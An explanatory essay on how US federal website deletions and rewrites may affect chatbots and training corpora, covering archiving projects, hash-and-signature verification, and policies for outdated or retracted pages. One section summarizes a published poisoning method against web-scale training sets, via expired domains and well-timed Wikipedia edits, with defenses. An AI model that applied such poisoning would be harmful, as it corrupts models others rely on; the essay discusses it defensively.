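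Hidden instructions are one possible explanation. A chatbot's operator usually gives it a system prompt, which tells the model how to behave and isn't shown to users. The reference to political commentary strongly suggests that America.gov has such an instruction. It doesn't show that anyone changed the instruction on launch day to protect Trump. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at OPM, told Lotz that factual questions about politics may be borderline cases of what a model treats as too political, so whether it answers is partly chance. Gemini and Grok may also treat different questions as too political, and the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours.

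The refusals were also selective. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), America.gov declined on Wednesday to discuss fraud in the 2020 election, a topic it had addressed the day before. It still rejected Trump's claim that day that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, again citing official price data. An instruction never to contradict the president would have blocked that answer too, so a rule about elections or "politics" fits the refusals better.

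The General Services Administration, which runs the site, didn't immediately answer Axios's questions about its guardrails, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. A tester with access to the system could separate the effects of changed pages and changed instructions by first swapping an old page for a new one under the same instructions, then changing only the instructions. Each version would need many repetitions, with stored answers turned off, because the answer in a single screenshot could result from a new rule or from chance.

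Even without that access, refusals and altered facts suggest different causes. If America.gov refuses to answer a question while the relevant page is online, the page's content is unlikely to be the reason. If it answers that a link between vaccines and autism remains possible and cites the CDC, the cited source is the more likely cause.

### How large could the overall effect be?

The changes are most likely to have a small effect on models that answer from training. Agencies changed a small share of the text on any major health subject, a court order restored many of the deleted pages, and developers still use old snapshots. Ordinary differences between chatbots are also large in comparison. In the March 2026 audit, Copilot got six more questions right than ChatGPT, although both ran on versions of GPT-5.3. Even that difference could be due to chance, so an audit of that size could detect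 the effect of an edit to one CDC page only if it changed many answers.

The case for a large effect starts with the number of people who ask. Siebielec and Raciborski cite estimates that 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT in July 2025 and that up to one in ten users asked AI about medical subjects. That would be up to

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

of all adults, or more than 50 million people. If the US changes made only one in a hundred of those people's answers worse, they would affect over half a million people. Random errors by different chatbots partly cancel out, but chatbots that retrieve the same rewritten page would all be wrong in the same direction.

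Audits could also miss the change because researchers use government sources to write them. Siebielec and Raciborski took their correct answers from a Polish government website, and Reis and colleagues took their myths from a German agency. This is normally sensible, but if an American team took its correct answers from the CDC's current autism page, it would mark a model wrong for saying that vaccines don't cause autism and give a better score to a model that had learned the rewritten version.

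The changes probably have little effect on answers about vaccines and autism, at least from chatbots that can search beyond government sites, because there is too much independent evidence for one page to reverse those answers. A large effect is more likely for national statistics that only the government collected, because if it stops collecting them, a search can't find new figures elsewhere.

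## How can public records be copied in time and the copies trusted?

Harvard's Library Innovation Lab began copying federal datasets on November 19, 2024, two weeks after the presidential election and ten weeks before US agencies got two days to take down material on gender in January 2025. Nobody can copy a record from an agency's site once it is gone, so archivists have to decide what to save before they know what a government will remove. They also have to watch for changes, keep copies where one accident or court order can't destroy them all, and be able to prove years later that nobody has tampered with the copies.

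### Listing what is at risk

Data.gov, the federal data catalogue, is the obvious list to start from, but it leaves out most of what agencies hold. Christopher Marcum, who estimated how many datasets the public had lost access to, said in an interview for the Library Innovation Lab's *Libraries and Public Access to Federal Data* (2026) that the catalogue listed about 500,000 datasets and that the true number was probably around ten times higher. Agencies lack the staff to list everything, and some of their older data is probably still on paper.

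The catalogue's total also depends on how the site counts collections. The total was about 364,410 in December 2025, according to *Availability of Federal Data* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. Marcum's higher figure dates from May 2026. Between those dates, the government began testing a new version of the site. The old version counted a collection of five datasets as one entry, while the new one counts all five. This change probably explains much of the increase.

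The Harvard team found in November 2024 that many of the catalogue's links were already dead, according to the Library Innovation Lab's *Preserving Public U.S. Federal Data* (2025). The new administration can't have caused this, because it hadn't taken office yet. Agencies break links when they reorganize their websites.

With so many datasets, rescuers need a way to choose which to copy. The monitoring project dataindex.us rates datasets on six points: whether past data is available, whether future data will be, how good the data is, whether a law requires it, whether the program has staff and money, and how current policy affects it. By June 2026 it had rated more than a dozen, according to the Library Innovation Lab's *An Automated Data Monitoring Toolkit and the AI Benchmarking Exercise* (2026).

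Rating datasets by hand is slow, so the lab tested whether AI could help. Ten information professionals each spent about an hour researching one dataset on three of the six points. They then gave ChatGPT scripted questions about the same dataset and compared its conclusions with their own. The lab reported no accuracy figures, and the participants weren't experts on the datasets, so it's unclear from this test whether ChatGPT's ratings are reliable. The lab plans to repeat the test with specialists.

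Official paperwork sometimes gives advance warning that a data collection may change or end. Agencies send requests to the White House budget office when they want to start, renew, change or discontinue a collection, and dataindex.us monitors these requests. But some surveys have ended without an announcement, and an agency can take down a web page without filing anything.

### Capturing pages and data

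Crawlers work well for ordinary pages of text. The largest crawl of US government sites is the End of Term Archive, which libraries and research organizations have made around every presidential election since 2004. *End of Term 2024 Dataset* (Alam and Phillips, 2026) describes the latest crawl. Six institutions, including the Internet Archive, Common Crawl and the Harvard lab, collected it between September 2024 and April 2025, so it covers the months before and after the first removals.

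The End of Term collection takes up 2,290 terabytes compressed. It already had more than 100 million unique web pages when the crawl was two-thirds complete, according to the Internet Archive's *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive* (2025). The archive also supplies the pages' text in separate files that total only 7.27 terabytes, or about 0.3% of the collection's size. The text matters most for training a language model, and it is small enough for many libraries to store.

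But the next End of Term crawl isn't due until 2028. For changes in between, such as the CDC's rewrite of its autism page in November 2025, people depend mostly on the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. Anyone can add a page with its "Save Page Now" tool. The University at Buffalo's *Government Information Data Rescue*, a guide for researchers, lists a tool that takes readers from any .gov page to a copy saved before January 20, 2025.

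Crawlers are much worse at saving databases than linked pages. A crawler can follow a link, but it usually can't fill in a search form or choose a county on a map, so it may save an empty form without the data behind it. Someone has to work out how the database delivers its data and write a program to request all of it. In *Ready Set Archive*, the Public Environmental Data Partners, a coalition that copies environmental data, describe doing this for complex databases such as the EPA's Science Inventory. Their copy of the CDC's Social Vulnerability Index has been downloaded more than 6,000 times.

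General crawlers also miss parts of very large files, because they limit how much they take from each address. Common Crawl cuts files off after a few megabytes, which is enough for a page of health advice but too little for a large table of measurements.

The Harvard lab copied the data files directly. Its first release, on February 6, 2025, contained 311,000 datasets and took up 16 terabytes (*Announcing Data.gov Archive*, 2025). By October, the archive had grown to 17.9 terabytes and had a search page (Library Innovation Lab, 2025). The program saves each new download of a dataset as a separate numbered version, so earlier versions aren't overwritten.

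The collection holds less than the figure of 311,000 implies, though. The lab calls its method a "shallow crawl" because the program saves only the files that a catalogue entry links to directly. Some entries link instead to a web page with a download button, which the program doesn't press, so someone has to collect those datasets separately.

Volunteers with the Data Rescue Project do more of this by hand. Three organizations of data librarians and archivists founded the project, according to Ithaka S+R's *Preserving At-Risk Public Data*. A volunteer claims a dataset, downloads the raw files, saves the web pages that explain them, and deposits everything in DataLumos, an archive at the University of Michigan. By October 2025 the project had saved more than 1,000 datasets. That's far fewer than Harvard's total, but a volunteer can notice that a codebook is missing, and without one a column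 of ones and twos may be impossible to interpret. In August 2026 the project began replacing its sign-up spreadsheet with a more automated process, according to *DRP Office Hours and New Data Rescue Workflow* (Narlock, 2026).

Nobody outside the government can keep a copy of restricted microdata, the individual answers behind many official statistics, so volunteers couldn't replace a file that an agency destroyed. To use the data, a researcher has to apply, swear an oath of confidentiality and work at one of about 35 secure sites. The application is supposed to take 12 to 24 weeks. These rules make sense because people answer surveys more honestly if strangers can't read their answers.

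### Detecting changes

A program can detect changes to a page by comparing two saved copies and marking the differences. Most differences are trivial, such as a new date or menu, so the hard part is picking out the few that matter. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (EDGI), a research group, publishes free software for monitoring government websites and retrieving old copies from the Wayback Machine.

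Comparing datasets line by line as text can be misleading. If an agency reorders a table's columns, every line will show as changed, although the data is the same. *Binoc*, a tool from the Library Innovation Lab, instead compares tables column by column and separates clerical changes from substantive ones. In the lab's example, it compares two quarterly releases, detects that one table's columns have only moved, and lists the change as clerical.

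The releases in the same example also include a database file in a format that the basic version of the tool can't read, so it reports only that the content has changed and lists the size as 12.0 kilobytes both before and after. With an add-on for that format, it reports that three rows have been added to a table of 84.

Users decide which changes count as substantive. One researcher might reasonably treat the change from "Gender" to "Sex" in the Veterans Affairs table's column name as clerical, and another might reasonably treat it as the most important change in the file. Either way, the tool would at least provide the note that most agencies left out.

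Auditing records across the whole government is harder than comparing two files, because the result depends on which list an auditor starts from and when. Marcum published code with the report, so anyone who doubts the total can repeat the checks and look for a mistake in the method. They can't do that with a figure that a news site took from the data.gov home page.

The Congressional Research Service used a simpler method, checking the Wayback Machine's copies of data.gov's monthly reports. By February 4, 2026, the reports no longer listed any datasets from six organizations, including the US Geological Survey, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Datasets from two others, including the National Endowment for the Arts, had disappeared from some reports and then returned.

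The researchers avoided calling this a deletion because an agency can drop out of the catalogue while keeping its data on its own site. An entry can also stay in the catalogue after the agency has removed the data.

### Keeping copies under different owners

Librarians have a rule for storage, "lots of copies keep stuff safe". It works only if the copies don't share the same risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance of losing any one copy over ten years. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three of three copies is

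0.05³ = 0.0125%.

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a single event that destroys all three, such as a court order or the failure of a company that stores them all. The chance of losing everything becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0125% ≈ 2.01%,

which is about 160 times higher. A fourth copy exposed to the same event would lower it only to 2.00%. It would help far more to move one of the three copies somewhere that the event can't reach.

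The existing copies are less independent than they look. Harvard's data.gov collection and the public copy of the End of Term dataset have different owners, but both are in Amazon's cloud storage. Most of the Data Rescue Project's datasets are in DataLumos, at the University of Michigan. Harvard and Michigan are both American universities that receive a lot of federal research money. In April 2025 the administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard in a dispute over how the university was run. The dispute wasn't about the archive, which Harvard's lab has kept adding to, but it shows how much pressure a government can put on an institution that holds copies.

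Having a library in another country copy the records seems to be the answer, and Cambridge University Library in England has joined the effort to preserve US federal data. Cook (2026), in *Preserving At-Risk US Federal Data at the University of Cambridge*, describes an event there in autumn 2026 at which participants worked through the Data Rescue Project's list. Several datasets had already disappeared from the agencies' sites, so the participants found copies in web archives and on mirrors.

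But the participants, who were in Britain, deposited what they had saved in DataLumos in Michigan, where American courts have authority over the copies. The event made copies that the agencies don't control, but it didn't put any under British law. To do that, the library would have to keep a second set on its own servers.

The Public Environmental Data Partners have also stored some of their copies abroad on Zenodo, a free repository run by CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Caralee Adams wrote in the Internet Archive's *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive* that the archive also planned to put the End of Term collection on Filecoin, a network that pays many unrelated operators to store files.

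### Threats to the archives

The Congressional Research Service notes a criticism that the Internet Archive could become a single point of failure because so many other projects rely on it. In October 2024, while the End of Term crawl was under way, a cyberattack took the Wayback Machine offline for days. The archive's data survived, but during the outage anyone who wanted an old version of a government page had to look elsewhere.

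Two lawsuits have also threatened the Internet Archive. Four book publishers sued it for lending out scanned books, and an appeals court ruled for the publishers in September 2024. Record companies sued over its collection of old 78 rpm records and sought several hundred million dollars in damages, which could have bankrupted it. The parties settled that case in September 2025 on undisclosed terms. A judgment large enough to close the Internet Archive would also have closed the Wayback Machine, even though neither case was about web archiving.

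Some websites now block the Internet Archive because of AI. In August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the archive's Wayback Machine from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit content from there to get around the site's restrictions. The New York Times was blocking the archive's crawlers by the end of that year, and The Guardian has limited access to its articles for similar reasons.

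The publishers' complaint is fair, since AI companies can use an open archive to get around a block. These restrictions make it harder to save reporting about federal web pages, though they don't stop anyone from saving the pages themselves. Much of the evidence on why agencies removed material in 2025 comes from news articles, which outlets can also change or delete.

Loss of funding is a slower threat to these copies. Grants from the MacArthur Foundation and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund support the Harvard project, according to the Library Innovation Lab's *Public Data Project*. The Data Rescue Project hired a metadata analyst and a volunteer coordinator in the summer of 2026 using money from a donor fund and anonymous individuals. Foundations usually give grants for a few years at a time, but a library has to store a dataset indefinitely. Storage costs also vary widely with the size of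 the collection. Harvard's copy of the Smithsonian Institution's open collections takes up about 828 terabytes, 46 times as much as its copy of data.gov.

The government's own archiving is shrinking too. The EPA kept a frozen copy of its site in 2017, but its *Web Standard* on archiving now carries a notice that the agency is no longer adding content to its web archive. On November 6, 2026, the Harvard lab published a mirror of that archive, with hundreds of thousands of pages, documents and datasets. The Data Rescue Project warned in August that the National Archives might close regional facilities, including those in Chicago and San Bruno, California. Moving paper records is riskier than moving digital files because many of them exist in only one copy.

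### Proving that a copy is genuine

Someone who uses a rescued dataset has to trust the agency that made it and everyone who has copied it since. Molly Hardy, who leads Harvard's project, points out in *Replication of Government Datasets and the Principles of Provenance* that printed government records were nearly impossible to forge because so many legitimate copies existed. But anyone can change a number in a digital table in seconds without leaving a trace.

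The basic tool for catching this is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, like Common Crawl's content digests. SHA-256, the method Harvard uses, gives a code of 64 characters, each a digit from 0 to 9 or a letter from a to f. The same file always gives the same code, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. Programmers often demonstrate this with a test sentence:

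| Sentence | First 16 characters of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | e4c4d8f3bf76b692 |

Changing that one word alters the whole hash. The two full hashes agree in only five of their 64 positions, close to the roughly four (64/16) expected by chance. Near-duplicate removal would instead treat two long pages that differ in one word as the same.

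If a website publishes a file alongside its hash, someone who breaks into the site can replace both, so the hash won't reveal the forgery. Older hash methods are also less secure. Zenodo lists an MD5 hash for the file of Marcum's report, but researchers have known for two decades how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. An MD5 hash will still reveal a damaged download, but it's poor protection against a determined forger.

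A digital signature links the hash to a person or an institution. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone can see. In outline,

signature = Sign(private key, hash of file),

and anyone can then run

Verify(public key, hash of file, signature),

which succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key. A certificate from a company that vouches for identities connects the public key to an email address or a web domain, such as a university's. Hardy compares the signature to a wax seal on an envelope.

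A signer, or a thief with the signer's key, could still backdate a signature. Archivists therefore send the signature's hash to an independent timestamp service, which adds the current time and signs the result. The service never receives the file, and its signed reply proves that the signature existed by that time.

### How Harvard signed its collection

Harvard packs each dataset in a format called BagIt, a simple arrangement of folders and text files that Kunze, Littman and colleagues (2018) define in *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)*. The Library Innovation Lab's *bag-nabit*, the program that makes the packages, works in this order:

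1. It downloads the files and records the messages its computer exchanged with the agency's server.
2. It writes the SHA-256 hash of every file into a list, the manifest.
3. It writes the hash of the manifest into a second, much shorter list.
4. It signs the second list.
5. It gets a timestamp for the signature.

If someone later changes a number in a table, the table no longer matches its hash in the manifest. If they update the manifest to hide the change, the manifest no longer matches the second list. If they update that list too, the signature check fails. They would need the private key to make a new signature, and even then they couldn't get a timestamp from 2025.

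The program's instructions recommend downloading the data on one computer and signing it on a more secure one, because anyone who stole the signing key could produce convincing fakes. Archivists can also include a file of notes that the signature doesn't cover, so that they can correct a description without signing the package again. The signature is therefore no reason to trust anything in that file.

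These checks use standard free software and don't need Harvard's website, so they would still work if the lab closed and someone found the package on another server. But researchers may find a way to forge the kind of signature the lab uses while the files still exist. Archivists would then have to add newer kinds of signatures and timestamps before forgery becomes practical.

### One signature for 311,000 files

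Harvard signs each dataset separately. A hash tree instead lets an archivist cover a whole collection with one signature. With four files, A, B, C and D, a program first hashes each file. It then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, and does the same for C and D. Finally, it joins the two resulting hashes and hashes them together. The archivist signs only this last hash, called the root.

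To prove that file A belongs to the set, the archivist supplies B's hash and the combined hash for C and D, so the user doesn't need the other three files. The user hashes A, joins the result with B's hash, and hashes again. The user then joins that result with the hash for C and D, hashes once more, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root.

Each additional level doubles the number of files a tree can hold, so the proof grows very slowly. Eighteen levels are enough for 2¹⁸ = 262,144 files and nineteen for 2¹⁹ = 524,288. A tree over 311,000 files therefore needs

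⌈log₂ 311,000⌉ = 19

hashes for each proof. At 32 bytes each, they take up 608 bytes, compared with about 10 megabytes for a list of all 311,000 hashes.

A tree also protects the collection as a whole. If someone removed a politically awkward dataset from a set of separately signed packages, the other signatures would still be valid, and a user might never know that the dataset had been there. With a tree, the remaining files would no longer produce the signed root. Separate signatures make it easier to add a dataset, however, because the archivist doesn't have to compute and sign a new root.

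### When a list of addresses stands in for the files

Some training datasets contain only web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately, by which time it may have changed. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Large image datasets pointed to many expired domains, which anyone could buy and use to put different pictures at the listed addresses. The team calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets.

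A second possible attack is on datasets that people copy on a schedule, such as Wikipedia. An attacker could make a false edit just before the copying starts, and the edit would stay in the copy even if a volunteer removed it from the site minutes later.

For lists of addresses, they recommended publishing a hash of each file alongside its address, so that users can discard any file that has changed. img2dataset, a commonly used program for downloading image datasets, can now do this check if the list includes hashes. But the check also rejects files with harmless changes. If a website saves its pictures again at a slightly lower quality, they all fail.

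Builders of text corpora mostly avoid this problem because they start from Common Crawl's files, which hold the text the crawler collected. But a government can cause the same problem as Carlini's attacker without buying anything. Suppose a researcher's 2024 list of trustworthy health pages included the CDC's page on autism and vaccines. Someone who downloads the listed pages today gets the 2025 rewrite, at an address the researcher chose because of the old text. A hash from 2024 would reveal the change, but recovering the old text requires an archived copy.

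### What a valid signature leaves open

Both versions of the CDC's autism page could have valid signatures and timestamps, which would prove what an archivist captured and that it existed by a certain time, but not which version is right. Nor would they show whether an agency got a table wrong, or falsified it, before anyone copied it.

A signed package can also be incomplete. If a data.gov entry links only to a web page with a download button, Harvard's program may save and sign that page without the data. The signature would still be valid, because nobody would have changed the package since the lab made it.

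Harvard's signature also doesn't prove that the file came from the agency. The lab made its own record of the server's messages, so a dishonest archivist could invent a file and a matching record, then sign both. There is no sign that anyone has done this, and Harvard's reputation would suffer badly if someone did. Users can get better evidence by comparing copies from organizations that worked separately. If Harvard, the Internet Archive and a volunteer in another country all have a file with the same hash, a forgery would have required all of them to cooperate or to copy from the same forged source.

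### What US law protects, and what Congress could change

American law protects government records better than it protects public access to them. Under the Federal Records Act, an agency must keep the official copy of a record for a set period, but it can delete what the law calls convenience copies. Some of what agencies post online may fall into that category, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov*. An agency can therefore legally take a dataset off its website as long as it keeps the official copy. The National Archives permanently stores only about 2 to 5% of records, and agencies may eventually destroy the rest.

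People can request the official copy under the Freedom of Information Act. If three people request the same record, the agency generally has to publish it online, so a few volunteers could in principle force an agency to repost a dataset it removed. But requests take time, agencies can refuse them under several exemptions, and they fail if the agency no longer has the file.

The law behind data.gov explains how agencies add datasets to the catalogue, but not whether or how they may remove them, and it doesn't require agencies to keep earlier versions. *Availability of Federal Data* sets out several options. Congress could, for example, leave preservation to the current mix of private and public archives and accept some losses, or it could require agencies to save their own websites every year or every quarter.

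A quarterly copy would have preserved most of the pages that agencies removed in January 2025. It could still miss a page that an agency published and rewrote within three months, and the agency that made the change would also hold the copy. Official copies would therefore work best as an addition to the outside archives.

Congress could also require agencies to keep every version of a public dataset online until the law allows them to destroy it. A researcher could then open the "Gender" and "Sex" versions of the Veterans Affairs table and see that the numbers were the same. This would address silent alteration more directly than the other options. Agencies would need storage and staff time, and they would have to label old versions clearly so that nobody used outdated health advice by mistake. The Congressional Research Service also suggests giving government reports permanent identifiers,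 like those journals assign to articles, so that a citation still works after an agency reorganizes its site.

The cheapest option would be to keep a history of hashes. Data.gov already shows a hash for each entry, but only the current one, so a user can check a file against the agency's current version but not its 2024 version. With a dated history, anyone could check Harvard's copy against the government's record without having to trust Harvard. At 32 bytes each, a full set of hashes for 500,000 datasets would take up only 16 megabytes. An administration that wanted to hide a change could also edit the history, so outside archives would need to save and timestamp their own copies of it.

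## How should corpus builders treat deleted, altered and outdated pages?

An archive that saved every federal health page in January 2025 also saved drug doses that regulators later lowered, guidance that doctors later replaced, and summaries of studies that journals later retracted. A corpus builder who restores all of it to protect a model from political deletion also restores mistakes that were removed by honest corrections. But if the builder restores none of it, an agency can change the training data by editing its website. The builder can't use hashes and signatures to decide which version a model should learn from.

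### Do models know which papers journals have retracted?

Scientific journals have a clearer system for withdrawing claims than most agencies do. The journal publishes a notice, usually with a reason, and marks the paper on its website, but AI models still miss most of these notices.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open models on 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models had no web access and had to judge from each paper's title and abstract whether it had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B correctly identified 29 papers as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 identified 19 (12%).

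The models had learned about a few of the retractions. All three correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas independent guessing at the same rates would have produced an overlap of about 0.5 papers. They also wrongly called ordinary papers retracted only 28 times in roughly 48,800 answers. But their explanations were often wrong even when the answer was right. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity partly to data fabrication, while the journal's notice cited an inaccurate account of the materials, measurements and data processing.

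The wording of the question may explain some of the failures. The models often replied that the supplied text mentioned no retraction, so they may have relied on the abstract rather than on what they learned in training. A chatbot with web search could also look for the retraction notice. But these were some of the most discussed retractions in science, and a model is even less likely to identify a fact sheet as withdrawn if an agency removed it quietly.

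Three papers in Thelwall's comparison group had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. The models recognized the retraction in eight of nine answers when they were given the full text. The word was in the prompt, so this doesn't show what models learn from training data, but it suggests that corpus builders should attach retraction notices to the papers. In a web corpus, a paper and its notice are often separate documents, and a filter can keep one and drop the other.

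### What happens when a model has seen both versions?

Keeping old and new versions together doesn't ensure that a model uses the new one. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts, which changed almost every address in the country. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 had learned about the reform. When asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised that rate to as much as 100% for some models.

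The position of the date also mattered. With reasoning turned off and the current date in the system prompt, where chatbot operators usually put it, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of answers. With reasoning turned on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guideline recommendations that had changed. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. When the question named the year of an older guideline, the models were only 25 to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines.

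The two results are probably compatible. Nearly all text about Vietnamese addresses predates a reform that is barely a year old, while some of the outdated guidelines go back to 2001, and doctors have had years to write about their replacements. Guan and colleagues also found that among current guidelines, accuracy was gradually lower for newer ones, with no sharp drop at a model's cutoff date. They suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training data.

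Even a model that is given the correction may apply only part of it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to medical recommendations, giving them the old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98% of the changes but fully applied only 78%.

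Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and judged fewer than half of the incomplete ones (61 of 144) to be clinically wrong. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence cut the share of answers that kept outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but didn't significantly increase the share that applied the whole change.

### Four policies for old versions

A builder could keep only the latest version of each page. This takes little effort and removes most outdated dosing advice. For some subjects, losing older text does no harm, as Li and colleagues found when they updated models month by month. But the policy gives an agency complete control over its own past text. The CDC's 2025 page on autism and vaccines would replace the earlier one, and a model would have trouble telling a historian what the agency used to recommend.

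Keeping every version of a page, with its date and status, preserves both the correction and what it corrected. But the status is hard to find out. A crawler records when it collected a page, but most of the health datasets that agencies relabeled in 2025 had no note about the change. Without status labels, this policy could easily produce the Vietnamese result, in which a model has learned the new fact but gives the old one.

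A third policy is to weight versions by how well they agree with independent evidence. If a corpus has n copies of each version and the builder gives each copy a weight w, the new version's share of the training text is

w_new n_new / (w_new n_new + w_old n_old).

In the earlier worked example, a rewritten page had 4.8 old copies and 1.2 new ones. A builder who wanted the new text to outweigh the old by four to one would have to count each new copy 16 times. If the builder first deduplicated to one copy of each version, counting the new copy four times would be enough.

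Choosing the weights is harder than applying them. Counting websites that agree would reward repetition, and most of the Chinese state-scripted text in CulturaX was on sites that had copied it. Using a model to judge agreement is partly circular, because the model was trained on much the same web text. People also dispute ratings of whole sources, which is why *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026), a study of fact-checking models, argues that such ratings shouldn't decide whether a claim is true.

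The easiest approach is to restore pages from selected archives, such as the 2024 End of Term crawl of government websites. This gives corpus builders well-documented text from just before the US removals, but it also includes agencies' errors from that time, such as overconfident pages on treating minors with gender dysphoria. Volunteers' collections are also biased toward the records that volunteers care about.

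Keeping every version of a page, with its date and status, seems the best default, at least for health advice and statistics. Where an old version could injure someone, as with a drug dose, it is worth giving the current version extra weight.

### How date and source labels work

A builder can put a short label, such as a website's name, in front of each document during training. If c is the label, training raises the sum

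Σ log p_θ(x_t | c, x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

so the model learns to predict the text given its source. Builders usually leave the label's own tokens out of the sum, because they want the model to use the label and have no need for it to predict one.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labelled documents with their web addresses for the first 90% of training and left the labels out of the last 10%, so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. The labels still helped when the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, so they seem to help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

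Labels can also steer a model after training. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before common-sense questions, their model answered 60.9% correctly. When they used the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, it answered 53.6% correctly.

Some labels help more than others. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training, but quality scores and topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) then found that quality scores do help if they are detailed enough. With those scores, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without labels. Developers already use labels in released models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model trained on text labeled by content type, language, subject area and source.

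None of these experiments labeled documents by date, which is the label that matters for altered records. The old and new versions of the CDC's autism page have the same address, so a source label gives both the same authority. A label would need at least the source, capture date and status, for example "cdc.gov, captured October 2024, replaced November 2025".

The closest test of dates, *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025), trained a separate small model on each two-year slice of a corpus from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions. For a question about a given date, the system left out every model whose slice ended after that date. This reduced errors from using knowledge of the future by up to 15%. Two-year slices are too coarse for the US changes, though, because a slice for 2025 and 2026 would contain both versions of the autism page.

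Builders can also teach a correction after pretraining. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on questions that contrasted current cancer guidance with the model's own mistaken answers. In the most effective format, several patient cases shared one list of possible answers. Accuracy on assigning cancer stages rose from 57.6% to 64.8%. Two methods that directly edited the model's parameters cut its score on a broader test of clinicians' requests by more than half, so they look like a poor way to fix one outdated dose.

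### TildeOpen and political filtering

Some builders remove political text outright. The Latvian language technology company Tilde trained TildeOpen, an open 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues explain in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) that Russian state-controlled media spread propaganda across the public web and that models learn falsehoods from it.

They first filtered out blacklisted websites, drawing on the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator, which restricts sites it links to propaganda. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian and strongly anti-Western material, so they used a program to group the Russian documents into 200 clusters by shared words, then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

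The reason is good, given the evidence that state-scripted text changes models' answers. The blacklist step is also fairly easy to defend, because outsiders can look up which sites a regulator has restricted and argue about each one.

The topic step is much harder to defend. A cluster about the war in Ukraine can include state propaganda, independent Russian journalism and a refugee's account, because all three use many of the same words. Deleting LGBT clusters could remove Russian-language health advice along with attacks on gay people, much as US agencies took down pages on HIV while searching for "gender ideology". The builder also decides which politics to filter. Tilde applied the topic step only to Russian, so it did not check other languages for propaganda in the same way. A company in Moscow could use the same program to delete clusters about Ukrainian history and give the same reason.

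If a builder filters nothing, the best-funded propagandist has the most influence on the corpus. But Tilde could have filtered more narrowly by searching for text that matched known state scripts, as Waight and colleagues did for China, or it could have kept the clusters and labeled their sources. The benchmarks for its base model tested grammar, reading comprehension and school knowledge, so we can't tell from them whether deleting whole topics reduced propaganda enough to justify the loss. Publishing the rule still helped others, since most commercial developers don't reveal what they filter.

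### One rule, four cases

A written rule makes it harder for a builder to treat one side's deletions as censorship and the other side's as corrections. It could consist of three questions:

1. What changed: a finding or recommendation, the wording, or only the public's access?
2. What reason did the publisher give, and what evidence supports it?
3. Do bodies that the publisher doesn't control, and that have examined the evidence themselves, agree?

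If the evidence for a change is specific and independent bodies agree with it, the builder favors the new version and keeps the old one only with a label that names its replacement. If only access changed, the builder restores the record with its original date. If the evidence is weak and independent bodies reject the change, the builder keeps both versions and gives the old one more weight on the scientific question. In every other case, the builder keeps both versions with their dates and favors neither. The builder doesn't consider the publisher's motive, because a change made under political pressure can still be right.

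The journal retracted the superconductivity paper and gave specific reasons for withdrawing the finding itself. Other people had also raised concerns with the journal about the electrical measurements. The corpus builder should put the retraction notice at the top of the paper's text, or leave the paper out if that isn't possible.

In January 2013 the FDA halved the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, from 10 to 5 milligrams for standard tablets. Women clear the drug more slowly, and tests showed that some people still had enough in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. Canada's regulator lowered its recommended starting dose for women a year later. The European Medicines Agency acknowledged the risk but kept the 10-milligram dose and strengthened its warnings about driving. Corpus builders should label old American pages as replaced and give the new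 ones more weight. The labels should include the country as well as the date, because a European page that recommends 10 milligrams may be current.

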